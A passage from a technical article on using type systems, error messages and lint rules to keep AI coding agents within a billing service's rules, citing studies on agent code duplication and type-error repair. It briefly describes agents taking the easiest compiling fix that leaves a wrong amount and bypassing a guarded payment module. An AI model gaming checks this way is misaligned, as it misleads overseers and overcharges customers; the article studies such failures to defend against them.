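    send_receipt(&invoice)?;  // error: this closure does not return a `Result`
    reservation.capture()
})?;
```

The callback has to return a `Settlement`, and `?` would return an error instead. The agent therefore has to decide what happens to the money if the receipt fails:

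```rust
with_reservation(&invoice, |reservation| match send_receipt(&invoice) {
    Ok(()) => reservation.capture(),
    Err(_) => reservation.release(),
})?;
```

The compiler can't check whether the decision is right. Many companies would rather take the payment and resend the receipt later, and an agent that doesn't know this may well choose `release`.

The types don't prevent panics, which happen at run time. If `send_receipt` panics, or an agent has left the placeholder `todo!()` in the callback, the program exits both functions, and Rust runs the destructor of `hold` as it does so. The destructor releases the money, but the bank may be unreachable then, so it also has to record a failed release somewhere.

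Leaks, by contrast, do no harm. If an agent calls `mem::forget(reservation)`, the callback can't produce a `Settlement`, so the code doesn't compile. *Linear Types One-Pager* (Wuyts, 2023) lists other ways to lose a value in safe Rust, such as putting it in a cycle of shared pointers or giving it to a thread that sleeps forever. None of these can affect `hold`, because it never leaves `with_reservation`.

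Asynchronous code is harder. While such code waits for the bank or a mail server, it exists as a future, a value that holds the unfinished work. When the customer closes the browser, a web server may cancel the request by dropping the future, and the rest of the code never runs. If `with_reservation` is asynchronous, `hold` is part of the future, so dropping the future runs `hold`'s destructor. But an ordinary destructor can't wait for the bank's answer without blocking the thread, so it has to pass the release to a background task. And if the program leaks the future, the destructor never runs.

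If the cancellation comes while the service is waiting for the bank to confirm a capture, the money may already have moved, so the background task must check with the bank before it releases anything.

| What happens | `must_use` | Drop bomb | `UseOnce` | Callback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The code ignores the reservation | Compile-time warning | Run-time panic | Build error | Compile error |
| `?` returns before the capture | No warning | Run-time panic | Build error | Compile error |
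| Other code panics before the capture | No warning | No alarm | Build error, even for correct code | Release at run time |
| The code calls `mem::forget` | No warning | No alarm | No error | Compile error |
| The server cancels an asynchronous task | No warning | Run-time panic | Build error, even for correct code | Release at run time, by a background task |

None of these techniques helps if the process itself stops, for example in a power cut. The service should therefore write each reservation to its database before contacting the bank, and a scheduled job should look for old reservations that are still open. The techniques also don't stop retry code from calling `with_reservation` twice and charging the customer twice, even though each reservation is properly settled. Preventing this takes the same kind of database update that `pay` uses to claim an invoice.

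Callbacks have practical drawbacks too. A commenter in a Hacker News discussion from August 2026 complains that a library needs separate versions for callbacks that can't fail, callbacks that can, and asynchronous callbacks. Code that holds several reservations at once has to nest its callbacks. The pattern also doesn't fit a shop that reserves money today and captures it when the parcel leaves tomorrow, since no callback can stay open across two web requests. That shop has to rely mostly on the database record and the regular job to make sure the reservation isn't forgotten.

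The module itself needs careful review. In *A Rust Design Pattern for Linear Types*, a forum thread about a related callback pattern, one participant mentions `extend_mut`, a library that ends the process unless its callback returns a certain value. One of its error paths once failed to end the process, which made the library unsafe until its developers fixed it.

The pattern carries over to TypeScript with fewer compile-time guarantees:

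```ts
await withReservation(invoice, async (reservation) => {
  await sendReceipt(invoice);
  return reservation.capture();
});
```

If `Settlement` is a class with a private field and constructor, the type checker reports a callback that doesn't return one. But TypeScript's function types don't include exceptions, so the compiler doesn't report that `sendReceipt` might throw. `withReservation` has to catch the exception at run time and release the money. An agent can also call both `capture` and `release` on the same reservation, which does no harm here because only the returned settlement takes effect.

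### Why Rust has no linear types

With real linear types, the compiler would reject the original three lines, and no callback would be needed. Rust programmers have discussed adding linear types for years. *Linearity and Control* (Wuyts, 2023) responds to Niko Matsakis's proposal for "must move" types, whose values a program has to pass on or take apart. It also recommends two posts by Gankra, one from 2015 on why `mem::forget` should be safe and one from 2017 on what makes linear types hard to model.

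The panics that defeat `UseOnce` are also a problem for built-in linear types. In a three-line asynchronous function that opens a file, parses a table and returns it, Wuyts marks seven points where control can return to the caller, several of them invisible in the source code. If a program holds a linear value at such a point, the compiler can't prove that the program will consume it. Since any function may panic, a program couldn't hold a strictly linear value across even one function call.

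Wuyts therefore gives linear types a destructor and has the language guarantee that it runs. This solves the problem of lost values, but it would help less with rule 4. If an agent forgot to call `capture`, the destructor would release the money and the code would still compile. In a later post, *Context Managers*, Wuyts (2024) distinguishes "unleakable" types, whose destructor always runs, from "undroppable" types, and sees more limited uses for undroppable ones. For the billing service, an undroppable type would be more useful because it would force the agent to choose whether to call `capture`.

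Rust's language team discussed undroppable types at a meeting in September 2024. According to the team's *Meetup 2024* (2024) notes, one participant wanted transactions that a program must commit or roll back rather than drop. For early returns, the notes suggest a `defer` block, which runs whenever a function ends. For panics, they list several options, including ending the process and letting each type decide, but record no decision.

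Generic code causes just as much trouble. Wuyts credits Gankra with an example that uses `map`, the standard method that runs a closure on an optional value if the value is present. Suppose an agent calls `map` on a customer's optional email address, passing a closure that captures the reservation and emails the customer. If there is no address, `map` drops the closure and the reservation inside it. To support linear types, Rust would need function signatures that show which generic functions may drop their arguments, and today's signatures don't.

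Adding it now would break existing programs. withoutboats considers a marker called `Leak`, for types that a program may lose without running their destructor. If `mem::forget` accepted only such types, every existing generic function that calls it would stop compiling. If Rust instead assumed `Leak` everywhere and let functions opt out, most generic functions in the ecosystem would need an extra annotation.

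Even then, the standard `Iterator` trait couldn't produce linear values, because existing code may assume that it can forget any item it gets from an iterator. So a program couldn't loop over a list of reservations and take each one out to settle it. withoutboats would have added `Leak` in 2015 but despairs of adding it today.

In the LWN discussion, a programmer called khim would rather start from the `const` trick and adapt the libraries than design new syntax, because the real obstacle is existing code that drops values when something fails. NYKevin objects that the requirement has to be in function signatures. Otherwise a routine library update could add one rare path that drops an argument, and programs that pass in undroppable values would stop building. This objection seems stronger for agents, which would face a build error with nothing in their own code to explain it.

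### The proposals in 2026

Rust has moved closer to a solution, though not close enough to rely on. The Rust Project's *Immobile types and guaranteed destructors* is an accepted goal for 2026 and 2027. It proposes three traits, or markers for what a program may do with a type:

- `Move`: the program may relocate the value in memory.
- `Forget`: the program may lose the value without running its destructor.
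- `Destruct`: the program may drop the value implicitly.

Types could opt out of `Forget` or `Destruct`. If the type of `hold` opted out of `Forget`, its destructor would be guaranteed to run after a task was cancelled, as long as the process kept running. But to enforce rule 4, the reservation type would have to opt out of `Destruct`, because the compiler would then reject any function that lets a reservation go out of scope.

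Most of the work planned for the first year is on `Move`, with a compiler implementation, a formal proposal by Wuyts and tests in the Linux kernel. For guaranteed destructors, the plan includes only a "design exploration" by Matsakis. Commenters on Hacker News pointed out that accepting a goal does not mean accepting a language change, and that the question of panics remains open.

Other work addresses the compatibility problem. *Only Bounds*, a June 2026 post on Matsakis's blog baby steps, describes a notation that lets a generic function declare that it needs less from a type than Rust assumes by default. The notation is meant first for types whose size the compiler doesn't know, but a Hacker News commenter explains that `Move` and `Forget` face the same difficulty. The Rust Project's *Library Trait Evolution Experiment* looks for ways to change existing traits, since removing a default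 requirement from a trait method is a breaking change.

### Mojo's explicitly destroyed types

Mojo, a newer language with a syntax close to Python's, already has what rule 4 needs. Mojo normally destroys a value right after its last use, but a type can opt out:

```mojo
@explicit_destroy("Call capture() or release()")
struct Reservation:
    def capture(deinit self) raises:
        ...

    def release(deinit self) raises:
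        ...
```

If a function lets a `Reservation` go out of scope without calling one of the two methods, the compiler reports an error that includes the message in the first line. An agent therefore learns at compile time that it forgot something and how to fix it. The feature's name is still changing. In the nightly version, according to the Mojo manual page *Requiring explicit destruction*, the type declares `not Deinitable` instead. The manual recommends the feature for types whose cleanup may fail and for types with more than one valid ending, and both descriptions fit a card reservation.

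Ovadia built linear types into an earlier language, Vale, before suggesting them for Mojo in a *Proposal* on Mojo's forum. One user there recalled wrongly assuming that a database library committed changes automatically at the end of a block. If the transaction had required explicit destruction, the mistake would have been a compile error.

According to the proposal, one drawback is that some generic functions need different traits to accept such types. A later reply in the thread confirms that Mojo has the feature, "although not widely used". Coding agents have probably seen few examples of it in training, so they may rely more than usual on the compiler's message.

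## Whether types make an agent reuse existing code

Rule 5 of the billing service requires all code to round amounts with an existing function, `roundAmount`. A function that everyone on a project is supposed to use for a given job is called a canonical function. In the first version, the agent's own rounding formula compiled because, like `roundAmount`, it returns a number.

Nobody seems to have published an experiment on whether protected types make agents reuse code. But there is good evidence that agents duplicate code, which gives some reason to think that types would help with functions like `roundAmount`.

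### How much code agents duplicate

*Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures code reuse with RepoReuse, a benchmark of 75 five-turn tasks set in five mature Python libraries. In each turn, the agent starts a fresh session and adds a new file, usually with three functions. Its files from earlier turns stay in the library. The instructions describe what the functions should do without naming any library function that would help. From the second turn on, they also list the agent's own earlier functions and encourage it to reuse them.

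The researchers ran four models (GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash, Qwen3.7-plus and GLM-5.3) in each of two agent programs. The first, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model only a command line, while OpenCode has separate tools for searching, reading and editing files. To decide what an agent should have reused, they took the existing functions that a reference solution calls. They then measured three things:

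- Reuse is the share of these functions that the agent's new code calls.
- Recall is the share that the agent read in the current turn. Reading one line of a function's body is enough.
- The duplicated-chain rate is the share of tasks in which the agent has so far rewritten at least one of these functions. Code counts as a rewrite if it doesn't call the function but calls at least 80% of the functions that the original calls. The measure ignores originals that call fewer than three.

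These are the averages over the eight combinations of model and agent program:

| | First turn | Fifth turn |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant library functions that the agent read | 83.6% | 35.4% |
| Relevant library functions that it reused | 64.5% | 61.2% |
| Its own earlier functions that it reused | 83.9% (second turn) | 69.1% |
| Tasks with duplicated logic so far | 13.8% | 50.8% |

Agents read far less of the library as a task went on, but they called its functions almost as often as before. Ma and colleagues suspect that the agents copied the calls from their own earlier code.

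The agents failed to reuse some of their own functions even though every combination read at least 98.9% of the relevant ones. In one task, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash wrote a function that centres a column of numbers within groups. In the next turn it read that function in full, then rewrote the same logic in a file of 262 lines. The reference solution called the earlier function and was 68 lines long. The longer version passed all ten tests, so the tests did not detect the duplication.

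The agents may have duplicated code at a fairly steady rate, even though the figure rose from 13.8% to 50.8%. The measure is cumulative, so it can't fall. If 13.8% of tasks gained a duplicate in every turn, independently of earlier turns, the figure after five turns would be 1 − 0.862⁵, or about 52%. A steady rate is still a problem for a project that runs agents every day, because each duplicate stays until somebody removes it.

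The reuse figures also depend on the reference solution, and another good solution might call different functions. Agents had instructions not to modify existing files, so they couldn't extend a function that almost did what they needed.

In a further experiment, the researchers varied the note about earlier turns for one combination, Qwen3.7-plus in OpenCode:

| Note about the agent's earlier functions | Own functions reused | Tasks with duplicated logic by the fifth turn |
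|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 89.3% |
| Names, signatures and behaviour | 67.8% | 69.3% |
| Full source code | 29.2% | 94.7% |

Giving the agent a short list more than doubled reuse, while giving it the full source code made no difference. The comparison is imperfect because only the list came with a sentence encouraging reuse. But the general instructions in all three settings asked the agent to reuse existing modules where that made sense, so encouragement alone probably doesn't explain the gap. The note accompanying the source code also described the files as earlier submissions, without mentioning that the agent could import them.

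Huang, Jaisri and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, looked for duplicated code in 617 pull requests, or proposed changes, to crewAI, an open-source Python project. They used a model to convert every function into a vector, a list of numbers that represents what the code does. After a separate tool removed functions that someone had only moved or renamed, they compared each new function with every function already in the project. They scored each pull request by the highest similarity they found.

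The average score was 0.287 for agents and 0.153 for people. The score measures how similar the functions are, not what share of the code is redundant. Most of the difference lay between 0.3 and 0.8, where two functions may be similar without doing the same job. Taking the highest similarity also raises the score of pull requests with many new functions, since each function adds another chance of a close match. The result is consistent with RepoReuse, but it comes from a single project.

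Instructions to avoid wasteful code seem to help only partly. In *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), 15 models repeatedly extended their own Python programs, and duplicated structure grew by 96% over the course of a problem. A prompt listing wasteful patterns to avoid reduced the share of redundant lines by 28% to 36% on three GPT models, but in most cases the code still deteriorated with each extension.

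### A `charge` function that accepts only rounded amounts

Suppose the billing service charges each tenant a fee through a function called `charge`. To enforce rule 5, the project can make `charge` require a witness that only `roundAmount` can create:

```ts
// money.ts
export class RoundedAmount {
  private constructor(private readonly cents: number) {}

  static round(amount: number): RoundedAmount { /* half a cent goes to the even cent */ }
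}
export const roundAmount = RoundedAmount.round;

// payments.ts
export function charge(tenant: TenantId, amount: RoundedAmount): void { /* ... */ }
```

An agent that has never opened `money.ts` writes the same formula as before:

```ts
const fee = Math.round(invoice.total * 0.025 * 100) / 100;
charge(tenant, fee);
// error: Argument of type 'number' is not assignable to parameter of type 'RoundedAmount'.
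```

The agent now needs a `RoundedAmount`. If it searches the codebase for that name, it finds a class with a private constructor and, a few lines below, `roundAmount`. The best fix is to delete the formula and write `charge(tenant, roundAmount(invoice.total * 0.025))`.

Unfortunately, there is a shorter repair:

```ts
charge(tenant, roundAmount(fee)); // compiles
```

On the $5.00 invoice, `fee` is already rounded to 13 cents when it reaches `roundAmount`, so the function returns 13 instead of the correct 12. The witness proves that the amount passed through `roundAmount`, but it doesn't rule out earlier rounding by other code. The type therefore forced the agent to call the canonical function but not to remove the duplicate.

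To prevent this, the project can also protect the input:

```ts
export class ExactAmount {
  private constructor(private readonly dollars: number) {}

  times(rate: number): ExactAmount { /* ... */ }
}
```

If `invoice.total` is an `ExactAmount` and `roundAmount` accepts nothing else, the agent's formula fails on its first line, because TypeScript doesn't allow multiplying an object. The correct code is `roundAmount(invoice.total.times(0.025))`. The error message doesn't include the name `roundAmount`, but the agent will find it if both classes are in the same file. The drawback is that the project needs a method for every calculation, such as adding amounts or applying a discount. It also has to restrict conversions between `ExactAmount` and plain numbers, or an agent can convert the total, round it and convert it back.

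### Why an error might work where the source code did not

Several results from RepoReuse and the crewAI study suggest that a type error would make agents reuse a function they would otherwise rewrite. This is an inference, because both studies used Python and neither tested protected types.

In RepoReuse, the agent could read the original function, write another version and still pass the tests. With a protected type, the agent's own version returns a value that `charge` doesn't accept, so the agent has to get a `RoundedAmount` to finish the task. If the project blocks shortcuts for creating one, calling `roundAmount` is the easiest way to get it.

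The error also doesn't depend on what the agent has read. This matters because agents in RepoReuse read only about a third of the relevant library functions in the fifth turn. The agent doesn't have to study the original function either, because the signature is enough to call it. The experiment with the three notes gives some support for this, since a list of signatures worked better than the code itself.

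There is also evidence that agents correct the problems an automatic check reports. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) converted written project rules into programs that check whether an agent follows them. The rules covered shell commands, coding style and the structure of the codebase. An agent running GPT-5.2 worked on 300 tasks in Python projects, with up to five rounds to correct its work using the error messages. With the checks, 88.3% of its patches had no violations, compared with 67.0% when it had only the instruction file. It also solved slightly more tasks, 57.3% compared with 53.0%.

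Sharma graded the patches with the same checks that had produced the error messages, so the agent's success isn't surprising. The checks also reported some false violations. People inspected a sample of 384 violations found in the existing code, and about 83% were real. None of the results concern reuse specifically, but they suggest that agents usually act on an error they can reproduce.

However, an agent that rewrites a function it has just read may choose the easiest fix that compiles, such as `roundAmount(fee)`. An agent also sometimes has a good reason to write a new function. If a supplier's contract requires rounding up, a type that accepts only the usual rounding makes the agent more likely to produce a wrong amount or an awkward workaround.

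A direct test would be fairly easy to set up. Agents could do the same tasks in three versions of one codebase. In the first, `roundAmount` returns a plain number. In the second, `charge` requires a `RoundedAmount`. The third keeps plain numbers but has a lint rule whose message names `roundAmount`. Comparing the second and third would help separate the effect of the type from the effect of a timely hint. Researchers would need to count leftover duplicates as well as calls to `roundAmount`, because a repair that adds `roundAmount(fee)` but leaves the duplicate in place would otherwise count as a success.

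### Duplicates that the types miss

The mechanism works only if some guarded operation requires the existing function's result. Most helper functions return ordinary strings, numbers or lists, which any code can use. If an agent writes a second function that formats an amount for an email, its string works as well as the first one's. The same is true of the function that DeepSeek-v4.1-flash rewrote, which returned an ordinary Python dictionary.

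Ordinary static typing therefore doesn't prevent duplicates. In *Type signatures as the human-AI contract*, a thread on the Scala developers' forum, a programmer whose agents write over 90% of the code describes how an agent creates an `HttpHelper` in one session, writes an `ApiClient` in the next without having seen the first, and adds a `RequestUtil` in a third. Another participant found their large Python project, written mostly by AI, painful to refactor because of the repetition. In their experience, types help where they can express the change, since the compiler then lists what needs fixing, but programmers still need other ways to avoid repetition in the rest of the code.

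A project could extend the protection by making the email function accept only a `FormattedAmount`. Doing this for every helper would fill the codebase with types that exist only to prevent duplicates. The technique makes more sense for functions where a duplicate would do real damage, such as those that round money, calculate tax or remove personal data from logs.

Even with a protected type, some amounts never reach `charge`. An agent may write a monthly report that recalculates the fees with its own formula and prints them. The customer then pays $0.12 but sees $0.13 in the report. `ExactAmount` makes this less likely, because the agent can't easily get a plain number to round.

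An agent can also bypass the existing code. It may write a function `chargeFee` that takes a plain number and calls the bank's software library directly, or define a `FeeAmount` type and a version of `charge` that accepts it. The second is probably less likely. *LLMs Will Cheese Your Types* (2026), a Haskell programmer's account of working with agents, reports that agents tend to squeeze new data into existing types and resist adding new ones. The remedy for both is to allow only `payments.ts` to contact the bank. Rust can do this by keeping the connection to the bank private. In TypeScript, any file can import an installed package, so the project needs a separate rule about imports.

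Inside the trusted module, the types do nothing to make an agent reuse code. Suppose a developer asks for support for Japanese yen, which has no cents, and the agent copies most of `round` into a new method, `roundYen`. Both methods may call the private constructor, so the code compiles. If somebody later fixes a copied bug in one method, it remains in the other. A structural test, which checks how the code is organised rather than what it does, can draw attention to the duplication. *Mechanical constraints for agents* recommends one that compares what a module exports with what it is supposed to export. A similar test could fail whenever `money.ts` gains another public way to create a `RoundedAmount`, and a person would then decide whether the project needs it.

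### Detectors, import rules and reviewers

Projects have other ways to find or prevent duplicates, and these also work for functions that return ordinary values. For the rounding formula, they compare as follows:

| Method | When it acts | Does it catch the agent's formula? |
|---|---|---|
| Protected input and output types | When the project compiles | Yes, if the code uses the protected amounts |
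| Duplicate detector | Usually when the agent proposes a change | Probably not, because the formula is too short |
| Import rule | When the lint tool runs | No, because `Math.round` needs no import |
| Lint rule against `Math.round` | When the lint tool runs | Yes, but not a formula with `Math.floor` |
| Inventory of existing functions | Before or while the agent writes code | Perhaps, if the agent consults it |
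| Reviewer | Before the change goes in | Only if the reviewer knows about `roundAmount` |

Duplicate detectors are good at finding copied text, but agents often write the same logic in a different form, called a semantic clone. No program can detect every semantic clone without mistakes, because deciding whether two arbitrary programs do the same thing is undecidable. *Detecting Semantic Clones of Unseen Functionality* (Kitsios, Sovrano and colleagues, 2025) tested how well AI models detect these clones, using the F1 score. This score combines the share of clones a detector finds with the share of its reports that are correct.

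Earlier studies had reported F1 scores of up to 97.8%, but they trained and tested detectors on clones of the same functions. For example, a detector might be trained on some implementations of a Fibonacci function and tested on others. When Kitsios and colleagues tested three specialised detectors on functions that were absent from the training data, the scores fell by 31% on average, and the best was 71.5%. Three general language models lost only 3%, but none scored above 69%. A modified training method and a better prompt recovered part of the loss. Language models have improved since 2025, so current scores are probably higher.

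Even so, a detector would raise many false alarms in a real project. One of the test sets contains equal numbers of clone and non-clone pairs, but in a codebase with 5,000 functions, a new function duplicates at most a few of them. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of pairs, it reports about 50 false duplicates for every new function.

Even a perfect detector might miss the rounding formula. Kitsios and colleagues count code as a clone only if it is intricate enough that a developer would rather reuse it than write it again, which excludes a single line of arithmetic. The formula also rounds some half cents differently from `roundAmount`, which makes the duplicate harmful but also means the two aren't equivalent.

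Import rules work best together with protected types. They can close the gap that TypeScript leaves open around the bank's library:

```js
"no-restricted-imports": ["error", {
  paths: [{
    name: "bank-client",
    message: "Only payments.ts may import this. Call charge() with the result of roundAmount() from money.ts."
  }]
}]
```

The project applies this rule to every file except `payments.ts`. An agent that tries to write its own `chargeFee` gets an error with the names of both functions it should use, which is more helpful than most compiler errors. In Sharma's experiment, no violations of the rules about code structure remained after the agent received its error messages. The remaining violations were all of rules about the source code itself, such as coding style.

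A project can show the agent what code already exists instead of detecting duplicates afterwards. pantry, a plugin for Claude Code, keeps an inventory of a JavaScript or TypeScript project's dependencies and exported functions and intervenes when the agent is about to add something similar. Its developer gives no measurements. RepoReuse suggests that an inventory would help but should be complete. When given a list of the project's own functions, Qwen3.7-plus opened about half as many files as without one, but its reuse of library functions, which weren't on the list, fell from 58.9% to 50.5%.

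Reviewers can judge things that no tool can, such as whether two similar functions should be merged. But a pull request shows only the changed lines, which usually don't include the original function. Huang and colleagues also used a language model to classify the emotions in review comments across 3,858 Python pull requests. Reviewers were no harsher towards agents' work than towards people's, and expressed less anger and disgust. The researchers conclude that reviewers overlook redundancy in code that looks plausible. The emotion data don't establish this, because a reviewer can politely ask for a duplicate to be removed.

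A checklist question such as "Does this function already exist?" is easy to ask, but the reviewer has to search the codebase to answer it. The programmer with the three HTTP helpers is stricter and doesn't let agents extract a new helper unless a person approves it and adds it to the instruction file. The same programmer admits to becoming careless while reviewing large amounts of tidy AI-written code, which led to several production failures. In the billing service, reviewers could reserve the checklist question for changes to `money.ts` and `payments.ts`, where the compiler can't detect a second rounding function, and for new helpers that return plain values.

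## How compiler errors affect an agent's work

How well an agent repairs a type error depends partly on how the message is worded, when it arrives, and how many other errors come with it.

### From the error to the repair

Suppose the billing service uses the repaired `list_invoices`, which takes only a `TenantAccess` and reads the tenant id from it. An agent writing an export passes the tenant id instead, then runs `cargo check`. The compiler prints, in shortened form:

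```text
error[E0308]: mismatched types
  --> src/export.rs:14:34
   |
14 |     let invoices = list_invoices(&tenant);
   |                    ------------- ^^^^^^^ expected `&TenantAccess`, found `&TenantId`
   |
note: function defined here
  --> src/invoices.rs:31:8
```

The message gives the type that the function needs, but not a way to get a value of that type. The agent searches the code for `TenantAccess`, finds `check_access` and adds the call, as it does when it omits the argument.

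The type's name is the agent's search term, so a distinctive name helps. If the project had called the type `Token` or `Context`, the search might return hundreds of lines of unrelated code. It also helps that `TenantAccess` and `check_access` share a word. Armin Ronacher, who created the web framework Flask, argues in *In Support Of Shitty Types* (2025) that a model needs only rough information about an object's type, and that matching the name in the error to the name in the source code matters more.

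A project can also put the solution into the message. Rust lets programmers write their own error text for a trait, which is a set of methods that a type can provide. `list_invoices` then accepts any type with the trait `ProvesAccess`, and only `TenantAccess` has it:

```rust
mod access {
    mod sealed { pub trait Sealed {} }

    #[diagnostic::on_unimplemented(
        message = "`{Self}` does not prove access to a tenant",
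        note = "call `access::check_access(user, tenant)` and pass the result"
    )]
    pub trait ProvesAccess: sealed::Sealed {
        fn tenant(&self) -> &TenantId;
    }
    // only TenantAccess implements Sealed and ProvesAccess
}

pub fn list_invoices(access: &impl ProvesAccess) -> Vec<Invoice> { /* ... */ }
```

The same mistake now produces the error "`TenantId` does not prove access to a tenant", followed by a note naming the function to call, `check_access`. Without the private trait `Sealed`, an agent could declare that a `TenantId` proves access too. The compiler doesn't check the text of the note, so if somebody renames `check_access`, the note will still give agents the old name.

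TypeScript has no such feature, but a branded type can carry a short instruction in its tag:

```ts
type TenantId = string & { readonly __brand: "TenantId: call parseTenantId()" };

listInvoices("42");
// Argument of type 'string' is not assignable to parameter of type 'TenantId'.
//   Type 'string' is not assignable to type
//   '{ readonly __brand: "TenantId: call parseTenantId()"; }'.
```

*Harness engineering for coding agent users*, an article on Martin Fowler's website, recommends the same thing for lint rules, whose messages can include instructions for the fix. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026) examines 3,001 error messages from 150 widely used servers for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to other software. It assesses whether the reader of each message can act on it. For example, an agent can act on "call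 `check_access` first" but can't do much with "ask your administrator for access". Its title gives the main result. One possible explanation is that, in earlier research the paper cites, the most capable models were the most likely to follow instructions in tool descriptions.

If agents follow instructions in errors so readily, a bad instruction is dangerous. In *How Rust's Compiler Catches What Coding Agents Get Wrong*, Love praises Rust's messages because they explain what happened, where, why it is a problem and how to fix it. Love's example is a program that uses a list after giving up ownership of it, where the compiler suggests cloning the list. That is good advice for a list of three numbers, but cloning an approved invoice would undo the protection against double payment. Rust's developers wrote the advice for Rust programs in general, so it doesn't account for which values a particular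 project should never copy.

### How much detail an agent can use

Language designers keep error messages short because programmers tend to skim long ones. *Type-Error Ablation and AI Coding Agents* (Krishnamurthi and Flatt, 2026), the most direct test of error messages, examines whether agents do better with more detail.

They wrote ten small programs in Shplait, a teaching language that works out most types without annotations, and made six broken versions of each. Every version had one type error, such as subtracting a number from a tree. An agent tried to repair each version with four kinds of feedback. In one, the type checker was off and the agent saw only failed tests. In the other three, it saw type errors of increasing length, plus test results once the program passed the type checker. The shares of successful repairs were:

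| What the agent saw first | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5, with meaningless names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed tests | 33.5% | 92.8% | 62.8% |
| The two conflicting types | 41.7% | 93.3% | 54.0% |
| The types and the place where they conflict | 47.8% | 94.2% | 65.8% |
| The types and all the code involved | 52.8% | 95.7% | 69.7% |

Qwen2.5-Coder, a small model that runs on a laptop, had a success rate almost 20 percentage points higher with the longest message than with failed tests alone. Most successful repairs took a single attempt, so the detail seems to have helped the model produce a correct repair on the first try. But with the AVL tree, a kind of search tree, Qwen made 44 successful repairs out of 60 when given only the two types, and 29 when given everything.

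Claude Haiku 4.5 repaired nearly all the programs whatever feedback it saw, but when the researchers replaced every name with two meaningless letters, its success rate fell by 26 to 39 percentage points. It fell most with the message that consisted mainly of two type names, which then led to fewer repairs than failed tests did. This supports the advice about naming, although the researchers also renamed the functions, fields and variables, so the type names account for only part of the effect.

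Of the 872 programs by Qwen that passed the type checker, 854 also passed all their tests. Each program started with exactly one mistake, and undoing it restored a correct program, so this result doesn't strongly support the claim, common among programmers who like typed languages, that if a program compiles, it probably works. An agent that repairs the rounding error with `roundAmount(fee)` gets code that compiles, but the amount is still wrong.

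Krishnamurthi and Flatt call their results very preliminary. The prompt told the agent that the program contained a type error even when the type checker was off, which may have put the tests at a disadvantage. Shplait is also unusual in leaving most function signatures without types. In 21 of the 60 broken programs, the reported line wasn't the line with the mistake, and in one case it was 44 lines away. When a function has a written signature, as `list_invoices` does, the compiler can usually report the error at the faulty call, so longer messages would probably help less.

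### The Pyrefly team's experiment

Repairing a known type error is easier than ordinary work, where the agent has a task to finish and type errors turn up along the way. The developers of Pyrefly, Meta's type checker for Python, tested this in 2026. They built a simple agent, gave it programming tasks with and without a type checker, and used tests to decide whether it had succeeded. Pyrefly's *Talk* at a conference on Python typing reports two versions of the experiment:

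| | Poorly typed code | Well-typed code |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | SWE-bench Verified, from open-source projects such as Django | MetaSWEBench, from Meta's own code |
| Type checker | Pyrefly | Pyre, its predecessor |
| Models | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.3 | Claude Opus |
| Effect on success | No meaningful change | From about 80% to 84% |

The agent also explored less, took fewer steps and generally finished sooner in the well-typed code. The errors in the poorly typed code distracted it from its task, and it instead repaired imports, missing attributes and mismatched signatures in nearby code.

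The experiment doesn't establish this explanation, though it is plausible. The two versions differ in their tasks, type checkers and models as well as in how well typed the code was, and any of these could explain why only one showed a gain. The gain is also small. If an agent tries each of a benchmark's 500 tasks once with a type checker and once without, a gap of four points could be due to chance. The team suggests repeating the test on well-typed open-source projects.

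The findings about timing may be more useful. When the code was checked only once, at the end, the models never went back to fix the errors. Checking after every edit worked best, especially when the results arrived in a message separate from the confirmation that the edit had succeeded. Even a report of zero errors helped, because it kept the agent from repeatedly verifying its own work.

Models often didn't run the type checker even when told it was available. Claude fixed whatever errors it saw, including irrelevant ones, while GPT stayed focused on the task and ignored errors unless the agent program made it deal with them. The team expects these habits to change with newer models.

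PyCon DE's *Type Errors for Better Agent-Assisted Development*, the summary of another talk about Pyrefly, lists three ways to connect a type checker to an agent. A skill is a text file that describes when and how to run the checker. A hook is a script that the agent program runs automatically, for example after each edit. A language server is a program that supplies type information to code editors. A hook seems safer than a skill because models often don't use the tools described to them.

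For the billing service, these results suggest taking care when adding protected types to an old codebase. If the project already has 300 type errors when it adds `TenantAccess`, an agent that forgets the membership check gets 301, and it may fix twenty harmless ones and miss the one caused by the missing check. The project can record the existing errors and show the agent only new ones, but some of those will be temporary. If an agent adds a parameter to a function, every caller is wrong until the agent updates it, so the errors after the first edit only point to callers the agent was about to update anyway.

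### The case for simple types

In August 2025, Ronacher, who likes both Rust and TypeScript, reached a less favourable conclusion about type checking. Without a type checker, agents in Ronacher's tests wrote TypeScript that ran but had wrong types, which somebody had to clean up later. They did worse with a check at the end. They found their type errors only after the code worked, sometimes tried repeatedly to fix them without making progress, and filled the context window with the attempts. Checking after every edit used even more of the window.

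Complicated types made this worse. TypeScript types can contain conditions and small computations, and some libraries use these heavily. When Ronacher showed agents the type declarations of TanStack Router, a library for moving between the pages of a web application, the agents guessed what the types meant and tried one useless change after another. Python's type checkers disagree about the rules, and agents had trouble with errors from any checker other than mypy. Ronacher gives Go as a good example of a language whose types are simple but strictly enforced.

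Ronacher gives no measurements. Ronacher and the Pyrefly team agree about the check at the end but disagree about checks after every edit, perhaps because the Pyrefly team used later models and had tried several ways of delivering the errors. Type errors don't necessarily use more of the context window than other kinds of feedback. In Krishnamurthi and Flatt's experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 read about 8,700 tokens per repair with the longest type errors and 14,700 with failed tests, because the test logs were longer.

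Newer models have weakened part of Ronacher's argument. Claude Haiku 4.5, released two months after the essay, repaired over 90% of Krishnamurthi and Flatt's programs, even though the type errors often pointed to the wrong line. Claude Opus 4.8 now fixes most of its own compiler errors in Rust, whose ownership rules are much harder than Go's. But nobody seems to have repeated Ronacher's test with a library like TanStack Router, so it's unclear how well current agents handle such types.

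In a later post, *A Language For Agents* (2026), Ronacher complains about missing types rather than complicated ones. Many modern languages let programmers leave out types that the compiler can infer. The reader then needs a language server or an error message to find out an expression's type, and Ronacher writes that agents struggle with this too.

Both posts support using the simpler techniques for the billing service. `TenantId` and `TenantAccess` are ordinary types with plain names, and the errors they cause are about as simple as Go's. An invoice type with four type parameters, or a callback whose signature begins with `for<'id>`, causes errors that are harder to interpret. If a project needs such a type, its developers can at least write out the signatures in full, add a custom error message where the language allows it, and put a correct example next to the definition.

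### What type checking costs

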